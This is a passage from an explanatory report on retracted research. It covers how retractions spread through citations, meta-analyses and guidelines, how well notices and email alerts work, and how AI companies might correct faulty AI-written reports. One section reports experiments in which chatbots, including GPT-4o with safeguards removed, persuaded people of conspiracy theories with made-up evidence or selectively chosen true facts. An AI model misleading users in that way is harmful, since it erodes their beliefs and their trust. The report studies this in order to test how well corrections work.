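Mentioning a retracted paper only to discuss its retraction doesn't lower a report's score. If two of a report's 40 supporting citations are to retracted papers without a warning, its score is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95.

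The score is 0.95 whether the report's main conclusion depends on those two papers or they only support a remark in a footnote. The reader should stop relying on the conclusion in the first case but can ignore the problem in the second. The water filter report cites five sources, so the retraction of Trial A gives it a score of 0.8 and removes both figures the district needs for its decision. If the journal had retracted the laboratory test instead, the score would also be 0.8, but only claim 1 would lose its support.

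A developer can also raise the score without fixing anything. Adding 60 sound citations to the report with 40 would raise its score to 0.98. Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, which discourages irrelevant references but not unnecessary ones. A report with no citations scores a perfect 1, because the formula then divides by one.

Most systems would score well on ordinary questions. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998, or about one retracted citation in every 12 reports of 40 citations each. The score is therefore more informative for developers on subjects that are contested or have a history of fraud, where retracted papers are concentrated.

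The score would be more useful next to a count of the main conclusions that lose their support, which a developer could work out from a record of dependencies. Chauhan's formula counts a citation to an AI-written report with no recorded status as sound, so the score should also come with the number of citations that nobody could check. A software package on R-universe, a directory of programs for the statistical language R, already reports checked and unchecked references separately.

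### Missing entries, false flags and old answers

Most AI-written reports have no entry in any status database, so a retrieval check finds nothing wrong with them. A tool can still check the papers a report cites, since most of those have identifiers. This catches claims that rest on retracted work, but not the report's own miscalculations or misreadings of sources.

Developers could fill more of the gap by publishing a machine-readable status list for the reports they release, like the history file that OpenAI kept for its manuscripts. For everything else, a tool could treat a missing status as "unchecked" rather than "current". One of Chauhan's examples takes this approach with a system's own reports, which stay out of retrieval until a person has audited them. Auditing every report on the web would be too slow, but a tool could at least tell users that nobody has checked the source.

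False flags could suppress sound research. A company might complain about a study that criticises its product, and if AI tools acted on complaints automatically, the study could disappear from thousands of answers without its authors noticing. Flags added by mistake can do the same harm. Tools that gather retraction data from the open web, as Consensus does, are more exposed to false flags than tools that rely on publishers' notices.

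Tool makers can limit wrongful removals by excluding a document only when its publisher, its author or a maintained database confirms the retraction. While a complaint is unresolved, they should keep the document in the results and label it with who complained and why. They could also publish a list of excluded documents so that authors can find mistakes and appeal. Some bad research would stay in use during investigations, but that is better than letting anyone with a grievance remove a paper.

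Finally, a filter cannot withdraw answers already given. A tool can save the sources behind each answer, recheck them on a schedule and notify the user if one has since been marked as unreliable. The package on R-universe does this for a saved bibliography, and a service that updates reports on a schedule, such as Elicit's, could do it for its own answers. The service still could not notify anyone the user had forwarded the answer to.

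## Do notices reach researchers and repair the work built on an error?

Journals provide the best evidence on whether notices work, because researchers normally cite the articles they use and anyone can look up those citations later. A post-retraction citation is one that appears after a journal has retracted the cited work. It isn't always a mistake, since an author may cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it or to explain why a review excludes it. The citation does harm when the author presents the retracted findings as sound.

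### Citations that don't mention the retraction

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million open-access biomedical articles for sentences citing the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) of these acknowledged the retraction.

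The researchers counted acknowledgments generously. Software searched the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. The researchers then read every match to discard false ones, such as a sentence about withdrawal symptoms. If an article acknowledged a retraction once, they counted all its citations of the retracted paper as acknowledging it. Counting each article only once per retracted paper lowers the share to 4.5%.

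Some authors had no real chance to mention the retraction. If a journal retracted a paper in December, an article that cited it in January counts as citing it after retraction, although its authors probably submitted it months earlier. This delay explains only the first few months of citations, and retracted papers are often cited for years. Authors also cited the papers in much the same places before and after retraction, mostly in introductions and discussions, which suggests they were using the papers for the same purposes.

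Cor and Sood (2022) covered all fields of research in *Propagation of Error* but read far fewer articles. Of 256 articles that cited a retracted paper a year or more after the notice, 234 (91%) mentioned no problem with it. One of their examples is a 2005 paper reporting that human stem cells could turn cancerous by themselves in the laboratory. Its authors could not repeat the result, other evidence indicated contamination by other cells, and the journal retracted the paper in August 2010. The paper had more than 375 citations by that year and gained over 400 more by January 2022, and most of the later ones did not mention a problem. One group cited it in 2012 as an obstacle to using a cancer treatment that they had found effective. Retracted findings can therefore hold back good research, when they warn of a danger, as well as encourage bad research.

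Citations of famous retracted papers acknowledge the retraction more often. Hsiao and Schneider's table of earlier studies includes one on Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. In that study, 72% of 502 citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the share was 47.5%. Few retractions get that much news coverage, and an error in an ordinary AI-written report would get less.

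Schneider had also tracked citations of one falsified trial of omega-3 supplements. Of 112 post-retraction citations, 107 (96%) did not mention the retraction. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) reports that researchers were still citing the trial in support of the treatment 11 years after its 2008 retraction.

The false result had also spread to papers that did not cite the trial. Hsiao and Schneider report that the case study examined 161 citations to 35 papers that described the trial's methods or results. In 23 cases, the citing paper relied on information from the trial without citing it directly. Software that checks reference lists for retracted papers would not flag these 23, because the papers they cite have not been retracted. Finding them requires a record of which claims depend on which.

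### Does a notice reduce citations?

The 5.4% figure doesn't show how many researchers the notices reached. Researchers who learn of a retraction usually don't cite the paper, so the figure doesn't count them. To estimate how often this happens, studies compare a paper's citation rates before and after its retraction.

Comparing a paper's citations before and after retraction can be misleading. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 792 retracted articles that had received citations. About 30% of them received more citations after retraction than before, which the article takes as a sign that retraction did not reduce citations. But a paper retracted after one year has had only that year to collect citations, and may then have ten years to collect more. The number of citations a paper receives each year also rises for the first few years and then falls. An early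 retraction can therefore seem to have no effect, and a late one can seem to reduce citations, even if neither changed anyone's behaviour.

*Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a control group of a similar number of unretracted papers from the same journals and years. It counted citations for up to five years before and after retraction. The table shows the average number of citations per year.

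| Papers | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| All retracted papers | 4.85 | 1.93 |
| Controls | 3.88 | 4.73 |
| Retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Controls | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 |
| Controls | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Citations to the retracted papers fell by 60%, while those to the controls rose by about 20%. If citations to the retracted papers had risen at the same rate as the controls, they would have reached about 5.9 a year, so retraction reduced them by about four a year.

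Citations to the papers retracted early more than doubled after retraction, from 0.62 to 1.53 a year, but citations to similar papers rose about ninefold over the same period. The retracted papers ended up with 70% fewer citations than these controls. Without the controls, the increase in citations to the retracted papers would suggest that the notices had failed.

Cor and Sood reached a similar result with about 3,000 retracted articles. They matched most of these with two other articles from the same journal, field and time, then compared how citations to the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Citations to the retracted articles fell by nearly half, while citations to the others stayed roughly level. The two studies' samples probably overlap, but they used different databases and controls, so their agreement is reassuring. Both used data collected by 2018, before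 reference managers such as Zotero began to warn users about retractions, so the effect could be larger now.

Raw citation counts also combine citations that endorse a paper with citations that warn about it. The Wakefield paper received 642 citations in the 12 years before its full retraction and 867 in the 12 years after, which Kühberger and colleagues offer as an example of how little retraction can do. But most of the later citations acknowledged the retraction, at least up to 2018, so the example mainly shows that many people were writing about a scandal.

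### Notices that came five years late

A 2026 analysis of one researcher's clinical trials found that editorial notices had almost no effect on citation rates. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes how Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland studied 172 papers by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. In 2019 they had reported concerns about all 172 to the journals, including irregular data and results that did not match the study design. Journals had since retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern about 38 and attached other editorial notices to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice.

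Citations to the papers with and without notices rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then fell at similar rates. The researchers found little evidence that a notice of any kind made a meaningful difference.

Delay probably explains part of the contrast with Kühberger and colleagues' findings. Notices on Asemi's papers appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were already near their peak. By then, the researchers told Retraction Watch, the trials were probably embedded in the literature and databases. Journals retracted half of the papers in Kühberger and colleagues' sample within two years, before the papers would have received most of their citations. Yet delay can't be the whole explanation, because the papers in that sample that journals retracted later also lost more than half their citations.

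The choice of controls may also matter. Kühberger and colleagues compared retracted papers with others from the same journal, mostly by different authors. The Asemi analysis compared Asemi's papers that had notices with those that had none. Someone who saw one of the retractions might have stopped citing all of Asemi's work, which would have reduced citations to both groups. Kühberger and colleagues mention evidence that a retraction reduces citations to an author's other papers. A comparison within one author's work would miss that part of the effect.

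Most of the notices were also weaker than a retraction. One of the researchers wrote in a comment under the Retraction Watch article that two publishers had posted many editors' notes on article pages and that databases had not indexed them. Someone who found the trial in a database would not have seen such a note. The analysis included only 23 retractions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of retraction itself.

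Jodi Schneider, who worked with Hsiao on the earlier count, is not convinced that the result applies to other authors. The researchers reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. That makes it unlikely that one careless publisher caused the result, but Asemi's papers may still be atypical. The larger studies are a better guide to the effect of an average retraction, while the Asemi analysis better reflects the late and poorly indexed notices that many faulty papers get, if they get any.

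### Emails to authors who cited retracted work

If researchers keep citing retracted papers because they don't know about the retractions, telling them directly should help. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, using RetractoBot, a system that emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. They randomly split 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in the first group, about 31 per article, and sent none about the second group.

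The researchers waited three months for papers already in press to appear, then counted new citations for a year. The emails made no significant difference to the citation rate, which was 0.007 lower in the first group (95% confidence interval, 0.055 lower to 0.041 higher).

The emails may still have informed some recipients. They went to people who had already cited the article, while many new citations probably come from researchers who had not cited it before and so received no email. The trial also did not count authors who corrected an existing paper or warned a colleague. DeVito and colleagues add that warnings in reference managers may already be having an effect, and these would reach authors in both trial groups.

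The authors' replies suggest that few had heard about the retractions. Of the 15,667 who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% said they had been unaware of all the retractions it listed. Few of the emails got an answer, and surprised authors may have been more likely to respond. But Sharma and Khurana cite a study in anaesthesiology in which 89% of authors did not know they had cited retracted articles. Some of these authors will have cited a paper before it was retracted, and nobody told them about the retraction.

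An alert may be more useful to people who have already built a conclusion on the retracted work. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested this with 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials by Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese bone researcher who, according to Medical Brief, fabricated data in dozens of trials. The team found 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that used these trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Some of these reviews and guidelines had informed Japan's recommended treatments for osteoporosis.

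Two researchers independently judged how removing the retracted trials would affect each of the 88 reviews and guidelines. They expected the findings of 45 to change, 39 of them substantially. Two of the 88 had been corrected before the alerts began. For the other 86, the team randomly varied whether they emailed one author or as many as three, and whether they included the journal's editor. They sent up to three emails if nobody replied.

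A year later, journals had corrected only nine publications, so at least 36 of the 45 whose findings were likely to change remained uncorrected. Those 45 were no more likely to be corrected than the others. Writing to three authors got a reply in 62% of cases, compared with 40% for a single author, but it did not lead to more corrections. Copying in the editor made no clear difference to replies or corrections.

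Every group in the trial received emails, so some of the nine corrections might have happened anyway. An earlier study by Avenell's group allows a rough comparison. According to its abstract, quoted in *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, only one of 68 publications that cited another set of affected trial reports appeared to have reassessed its findings by 2018. The emails may have helped a little. But replies came for about half the publications and only about a tenth were corrected, so not knowing about the errors was not the only obstacle. Correcting a review means redoing the analysis, and its authors may have moved on to other work.

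Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark a publication that cites retracted work until its authors have resolved the concern. This is a better default than waiting for the authors, because it warns readers even if nobody redoes the analysis. A journal can add a flag as soon as it learns of the retraction and remove it if the publication's conclusion holds.

### How one bad trial changes an average

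Many of the affected publications include a meta-analysis, which averages the results of several studies. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell how much a retracted trial contributed to it.

Suppose three trials measure how much a teaching method raises test scores, on a scale where zero means no effect. They find effects of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60. All three are equally precise, with a standard error of 0.10 (a measure of how far chance might have moved each result). Because they are equally precise, the meta-analysis gives them equal weight:

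(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.25

The standard error of an average of equally precise results is the standard error of one result divided by the square root of the number of results. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. A journal then retracts the third trial.

| | Average effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trials | 0.25 | 0.10 ÷ √3 = 0.058 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
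| Without the third | 0.075 | 0.10 ÷ √2 = 0.071 | −0.06 to 0.21 |

With all three trials, the whole interval is above zero, so the method seems to work. Without the third, the average falls by 70% and the interval includes zero. The method may still help a little, but the remaining trials can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Anyone who quoted the 0.25 would need to replace the number and withdraw the conclusion that the method works.

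That calculation assumes that the three trials measured the same effect. The third result is so far from the others that many analysts would instead use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials. In a standard version of that model, the average of all three is still 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.59. The bad trial then makes the evidence look more uncertain instead of creating a false finding. Removing it makes the estimate more precise, even though less data remains.

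The number of trials matters too. If 19 trials of the same precision averaged 0.075 and a twentieth found 0.60, the overall average would be 0.10. Removing the twentieth would lower the average by a quarter, to 0.075, but the interval, from 0.03 to 0.12, would still support a small benefit.

### Retracted trials in medical reviews

In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled results from at least one of them. They reproduced the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses in these reviews, then recalculated each result without the retracted trials.

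The direction of the average effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for example from a benefit to a harm. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, meaning the result crossed the conventional line between a detectable effect and one that chance could explain. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. In about four in five meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance changed. Small meta-analyses were more vulnerable, as in the invented example.

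Not all of these changes show that the retracted data were wrong. Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data and can change a borderline result. Trials retracted for reasons other than faulty data would make a useful comparison, but Xu and colleagues report identical results, including confidence intervals, for this group and for all meta-analyses of benefits. One set may be a copying error, so the comparison is hard to use.

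Removing a trial can also reveal an effect. One review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of dominant follicles (those most likely to release an egg). With four trials, the difference was −0.40, and the interval from −1.68 to 0.89 left its direction unclear. Without the one retracted trial, the difference was 0.20 in the other direction, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23. A 2019 guideline used evidence from this review when it recommended against giving drugs of letrozole's type alone, on the grounds that they had no advantage over clomiphene. The corrected result does not settle whether the recommendation is wrong, because patients want a pregnancy and the result only counts follicles, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the change matters.

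Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from 68 reviews whose results had changed substantially. The documents in this count are not necessarily wrong. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cites a review in which 19 trials had seemed to favour one drug over another. Only three of those trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference, but the guideline had never used that comparison. It did cite the review to support the general safety of anti-nausea drugs, and journals have retracted all eight trials that the review had pooled to assess dizziness as a side effect of one drug. The count also misses other affected guidelines, because the team searched only in English and did not look for guidelines that cited the retracted trials directly.

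In 324 of the 847 reviews (38%), a journal had retracted at least one of the trials before the review came out. Checking the references shortly before publication could have caught the problem in most of these reviews. The other 523 came out before any of their trials were retracted, so only a later update could repair them. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

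### A withdrawn average about ChatGPT

A meta-analysis can itself be retracted. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT in education, which concluded that the chatbot had a large positive effect on students' performance. The publisher retracted it on 22 April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The authors had not responded to the journal's questions about the retraction.

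Eleven months is fast for a retraction, but by then the paper had more than 500 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals, and nearly half a million readers. A typical retracted paper in Kühberger and colleagues' sample received about five citations a year before its retraction. On a popular subject, hundreds of papers can cite an article before it is retracted, even if the journal acts within a year. The number of people who have already used a claim is therefore a better measure of delay than the number of months.

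Experts had spotted problems much earlier. Shortly after publication, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi warned on LinkedIn that the analysis seemed to combine incompatible studies of different students and teaching methods. Most people who later cited the paper probably never saw that post. An expression of concern on the article itself, published while the journal investigated, would have been more likely to reach them.

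The retraction also affects some citing papers more than others. An author who quoted the average effect has lost the evidence for it, while one who mentioned the paper only as an example of research on ChatGPT may need to change one sentence. The retraction doesn't invalidate the 51 underlying studies, so it doesn't require changes from anyone who relied directly on one of them. However, Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that researchers could have completed so many rigorous studies so soon after ChatGPT's release. Producing a new average would therefore require re-examining each study as well as correcting the calculation.

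### Finding the affected work without its authors

A publisher of reviews can itself check which of them include retracted studies. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, announced a system for doing this in June 2026. The system uses the Retraction Watch Database to mark retracted studies in Cochrane's register of trials and matches them to the studies included in its reviews. Staff then apply a set of rules to judge whether removing a study would change a review's findings. According to Retraction Watch's news roundup *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, the system had already found dozens of reviews, out of more than 9,500, that need a closer look.

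Cochrane has two advantages over Avenell and colleagues. It keeps a structured list of the trials in each review, and it publishes the reviews itself, so it doesn't have to persuade another journal to act. But Cochrane reviews made up only about 17% of the affected meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues found, and it is too early to say how many corrections the system will produce.

The *Feet of Clay* detector, run by IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse, lists articles that cite retracted papers or papers under an expression of concern. The site describes the listed articles as likely to be unreliable. That is too strong for an article that mentions a retracted paper only in passing, but editors can use the list to decide what to check first. The detector relies on a citation index, so it can't list a document whose references nobody has indexed.

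Retractions seldom lead to further retractions. Sharma and Khurana examined 197,163 citations to papers that journals had retracted for plagiarism or fake peer review. Only 3,613 (1.8%) came from papers that were also retracted. Most of the other citing papers probably did not need retracting, because a paper can cite another without depending on it. The 1.8% may also overstate how often one retraction causes another. Where the reason was known, about half of the retracted citing papers had been retracted for the same kind of misconduct as the paper they cited, and many of these may have come from the same dishonest authors or paper mills.

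Errors can also persist where anyone is free to correct them. Wikipedia editors don't need a journal's consent or an author's reply, but someone still has to notice that a source has been retracted. A study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers, summarised by Retraction Watch, found that corrections often took years. Editors had added just over half of the citations before the retraction, and the median time to correct these was 3.68 years. They added another fifth after the retraction, with no warning to readers.

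### What changes when the report has no journal

Some of these findings should apply to AI-written reports in any form. A notice helps most before people have used a claim, and an AI company can act far faster than a journal, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. An error can also survive in a document whose cited sources all look sound. AI systems that write from reviews and summaries are especially likely to repeat such errors, because they may never check the retracted original study.

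The estimate that retraction cuts citations by half or more probably does not apply to most AI-written reports. It comes from papers marked as retracted in PubMed or Web of Science, which many researchers search, and most AI-written reports are not in any database that could mark them. The editors' notes on Asemi's trials are a closer comparison, since databases did not index many of those notes either. Researchers found little sign that the notes changed anything.

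Email alerts depend on knowing whom to write to. DeVito and colleagues could contact only authors with public addresses, and Avenell and colleagues could write to a named author and an editor for each review. A company whose AI system delivers reports through user accounts has a better list of direct readers than any journal, but the list leaves out people who received a report from another reader.

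Both email trials also left all the correction work to the recipient. An AI company could instead send the user the affected sentence, the reason it is wrong and a recalculated figure, so that the user only has to check the replacement and paste it in. Neither trial tested such an alert, which might lead to a higher correction rate than nine out of 88.

Recalculation should be easier for an AI-written report if the system saves its data. Xu and colleagues trained 60 student volunteers to extract the numbers from published meta-analyses but could not exactly reproduce 193 of 4,095 results, often because the articles had not fully reported the data or methods. An AI system that keeps a table of each study's effect and standard error can remove a study's row and recompute the average in seconds, and can do the same for every other report that used the study. A person still has to judge whether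 the recommendation holds, as with the two fertility drugs.

Measuring whether these efforts work would be harder for AI-generated reports than for journal papers, because citation indexes do not record private uses of a report. If a company withdraws a report and sees no further use of it, people may have stopped relying on it, or they may be using it where the company cannot see. To find out, the company could borrow RetractoBot's design and send a detailed correction to a random half of the users who received the faulty report and a plain notice to the rest, then ask both groups a few months later which figure they are using.

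## Do readers change their minds after a correction?

Many researchers go on citing retracted papers, even though databases flag most retractions. Ordinary readers are less likely to learn about an error, because few of them look up a paper a second time. A correction may never reach the people who saw the false claim, or it may reach them without changing their beliefs. The evidence suggests that failing to reach them is the bigger problem.

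### Attention before and after a retraction

The company Altmetric scores papers on the attention they get in the news and on social media. Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, compared the scores of 3,097 retracted articles with those of their retraction notices. The article scored higher in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016, but most of the articles had attracted almost no attention. Among the 168 popular articles, the article scored higher in 156 cases, and ten of their notices got no attention.

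The researchers chose the popular articles by the articles' own scores, which partly guaranteed that the notices would score lower. The notices would have done better if the researchers had picked the most discussed notices instead. Even so, popular articles misinform the most people, and most of their notices reached a much smaller audience.

News coverage shows a similar gap. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, counted mentions of 15,461 retracted articles. News outlets mentioned 689 of them before retraction, 587 afterwards and 1,013 in total, so 263 were mentioned both before and after. Altmetric found no later news mention for the other 62% of the articles covered before retraction. It misses some coverage, especially in languages other than English, so the true share may be lower. Still, someone who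 read about one of these findings in a newspaper probably did not learn of its retraction there.

Retraction notices also come late. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, matched 3,851 retracted papers with similar papers from the same journals. The retracted papers got more mentions than the matched papers in the six months after publication, even in news outlets known for good science reporting. That interest had faded by the time of the retraction, and 93.6% of the retracted papers received no mentions in the month before they were retracted. Most later discussion of the papers was about the retraction.

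Peng and colleagues correctly conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention to bad papers, but there was little attention left to reduce. Past readers could still learn from a notice that they had believed something false, but the researchers did not measure whether this happened.

Some claims even spread after retraction. Serghiou and colleagues describe an article on branding school lunches that received four approving tweets before its retraction and 743 afterwards. All but one of the later tweets repeated the same sentence, which suggested that stickers lead children to choose fruit over cookies.

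All three studies count posts and news stories rather than people. The readers who shared a paper in its first week may not follow the accounts that later announce its retraction. Researchers would have to track the same people over time to learn how many readers of a false claim see the correction. An AI company could do this through its user accounts.

### The warehouse fire

People can remember that a claim was withdrawn and still reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration, published by Johnson and Seifert in 1994.

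Participants read a series of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early message implies that someone carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some participants later read that the closet held no such materials. Everyone then answers questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Participants who saw the correction often still blame the gas cylinders, even when they can recall it.

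A likely reason is that the correction removes the cause of the fire and puts nothing in its place. In another version, a further message says the fire was arson. Earlier experiments found that this alternative explanation greatly reduced mentions of the paint and gas. Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the test online with 78 people. Both the plain correction and the one with an alternative reduced such mentions, but with only 21 people in one group and 25 in the other, the test was too small to show whether the alternative helped more.

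The influence that remains after a correction also varies with the claim. In one experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, negative misinformation still affected people's attitudes after a correction, but positive misinformation did not. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative misinformation had affected attitudes more to begin with.

The danger with a research report is that readers may keep the conclusions they drew before the correction. In the invented report on water filters, an official might remember that a journal retracted Trial A and still budget for 3,000 fewer cases of diarrhoea.

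### How much influence remains

On average, false claims have only a small influence on people after a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and measured the remaining influence as a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections removed the false claim's effect entirely. The result barely reached statistical significance.

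In a later meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín (2023) reached a seemingly much more pessimistic conclusion, that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, not successful. This conclusion depends on an unusual measure that pools two effects, counting the drop in belief after a correction as positive and the false claim's remaining effect as negative. Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate its truth at 40 out of 100, people who saw only the claim rate it at 60, and people who also saw a correction rate it at 50. The correction lowered belief by 10 points, and 10 points of the claim's effect remain. The two cancel out, although the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

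Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this pooling had produced the null result. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the measure because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, not only whether they weaken it. They also reported the effect of corrections alone, which was 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.28 to 0.50). With an effect of that size, about 65% of readers who saw no correction believe the claim more strongly than the average reader who saw one. This figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to issue a correction, since the alternative is to leave readers with the false claim.

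The average of 0.39 may be too high, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, makes the more basic objection that nobody should take such averages at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

The meta-analysis also needed a correction. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, by Hu, Lu and Yang, reran the original code on the original data and confirmed the main results, but rerunning an analysis can't catch wrong numbers in the data. In their reply to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín explain that they later rechecked the effect sizes they had entered, and the pooled figure fell from 0.19 to 0.11. Neither figure was statistically significant.

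The effect of a correction also varies widely around the average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the error. They work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. An AI-written report with many citations looks credible, and its readers may not see a correction notice for weeks.

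The effect of a correction can also fade. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, with other factors set aside, a correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people relied on a false claim when they were tested immediately, but only 7% when they were tested after a delay. The false claim's influence also fell, from 43% to 15%, so people were probably forgetting both the claim and the correction.

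Almost all of this evidence comes from short tasks. Participants in the online warehouse study typically finished in 11 minutes, earned $2 and had no stake in the answer. An analyst who has put a false figure into a budget has a reason to resist the correction, because accepting it means redoing work, but would also be embarrassed to keep a number known to be wrong. Walter and Murphy found in *How to Unring the Bell* that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation invented for experiments, so the laboratory results probably somewhat overstate how well corrections work.

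### DebunkBot and its expression of concern

Most corrections in these experiments are the same text for every reader. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) considers this a limitation of the whole field and credits DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, with overcoming it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether counterevidence works better when it answers a person's own reasons for their belief.

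In one study, 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that seemed to support it, then discussed it with the chatbot over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true, the Science Media Centre reports.

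In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not screened participants as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reanalysed the raw data and sent *Science* the new results. They report that the new results match the original findings in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating the new results when the notice appeared.

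The main finding will probably hold up. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Stray rows in the original dataset could not have affected those experiments. Until *Science* finishes its evaluation, readers can reasonably rely on the direction of the effect, but not on the exact figure of 20%.

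The notice is also a good example of a flag. *Science* published it about a month after the researchers reported the problem, and it states what is in doubt, what the researchers believe and what the journal is doing. By the time the notice appeared, though, the paper had received 192 citations, won a major prize and been covered in several national newspapers.

### When the AI system was the source of the error

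DebunkBot corrected beliefs that people already held. In newer experiments, an AI system first misled people and then corrected what it had told them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it and was free to make up evidence.

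In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for the theory and raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation refuted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. Corrections also reversed the effect in a later experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

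Belief probably fell below its starting level because the second conversation gave people new reasons to doubt the theory. This is encouraging for AI companies, since the same kind of system that made the error also repaired it. But the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, in people who had been unsure from the start. They also asked directly whether the theory was true, and the warehouse experiment shows that people can answer that kind of question correctly and still use the false claim in their reasoning. Because every misled participant got the full conversation, the results don't show whether a two-line notice would have worked as well.

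Before the correction, participants did not seem to sense that anything was wrong. They rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than other participants rated the arguments against it, and their trust in AI increased more. Users who get a false answer from a chatbot therefore have little reason to look for a correction, so the company has to send it to them.

In another experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information. It still raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points when it argued for it, often by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. As with omissions, the publisher would then have to correct the conclusion rather than a single sentence.

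Who delivers the correction seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the chatbot's arguments still worked when participants thought they came from a human. In a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima, Rand described unpublished experiments in which a condescending chatbot was somewhat less effective than a neutral one, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. An AI company should therefore keep its notices polite and factual.

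### What a notice should say and where it should go

Connor Desai and Reimers cite evidence that corrections work better when they repeat the false claim, though some writers avoid doing so for fear of making it more familiar. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) cites a comparison between an ordinary fact-check, which puts the false claim first, and a "truth sandwich", which states the truth before and after it. The truth sandwich was less effective, though readers were less suspicious of the motives behind it. A notice should therefore quote the wrong sentence, so that readers can recognise what they read.

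It should also give readers something to use in its place. For the water filter report, the notice could read:

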